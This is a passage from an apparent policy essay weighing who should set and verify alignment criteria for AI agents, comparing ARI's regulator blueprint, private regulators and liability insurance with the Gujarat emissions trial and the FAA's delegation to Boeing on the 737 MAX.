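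ARI's blueprint would adopt part of this design. In its final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. But the Gujarat trial also relied on the repeated measurements, which were possible because anyone with the right instrument can measure the dust in a chimney. If two verifiers disagreed about whether the coding agent was aligned, nobody could settle it by measuring again. Hadfield's proposal has the same problem, because a government that can't measure alignment can't tell which private regulator's clients are doing badly on it.

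The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a strong reason to judge risks carefully because their own money would be at stake. But they would need records of past losses to set a price, and they couldn't cover a catastrophe larger than their capital. Nuclear insurers could use INPO's inspections, but AI insurers have no good alignment test to use. They would need one as much as regulators do, and might pay for research to develop it.

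### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Boeing's employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new program, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing it did not know about the change. MCAS contributed to both fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

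The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, described the pressure on Boeing's employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing selects to act for it and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

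The FAA already had criteria for dangerous faults, so a missing standard doesn't explain this failure. The FAA had delegated so much that its own officials no longer knew enough to question Boeing's conclusions. A government that left alignment testing to private verifiers could lose its expertise in the same way. ARI tries to prevent this by having the government permanently carry out a share of the examinations for every type of risk.

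### What a different rule-maker could change

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators need measurement standards, and that companies must be required to fix the faults those evaluators find. Congress could pass a law requiring those repairs, but the law couldn't create a valid measure of alignment. Semafor's columnist compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s and says there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. If the coding agent's developer submitted the same 1,000 clean runs to ARI's regulator, the companies' authority and a licensed verifier, none of them would have a scientific basis for saying whether that was enough.

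The choice of who sets the criteria could still affect how quickly the science improves. A government could require every developer to report its agents' test scores and later violations in the same format, so that researchers could check whether the scores predict violations. An industry body could collect the same data from its members, but the companies with the worst results would have the most reason not to join. Competing private verifiers might treat their data as trade secrets unless their licenses required them to share it.

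The choice of who sets the criteria would also affect who has an incentive to admit that the science is missing. A private verifier would have no certificates to sell if it told every client that their model's alignment couldn't be verified. An industry body would have to tell its own members that none of their models qualified. A regulator with its own budget could admit the gap more easily. But under ARI's rule about disputed protections, that admission could halt every frontier developer, so companies and Congress would press the regulator hard to declare some test good enough.
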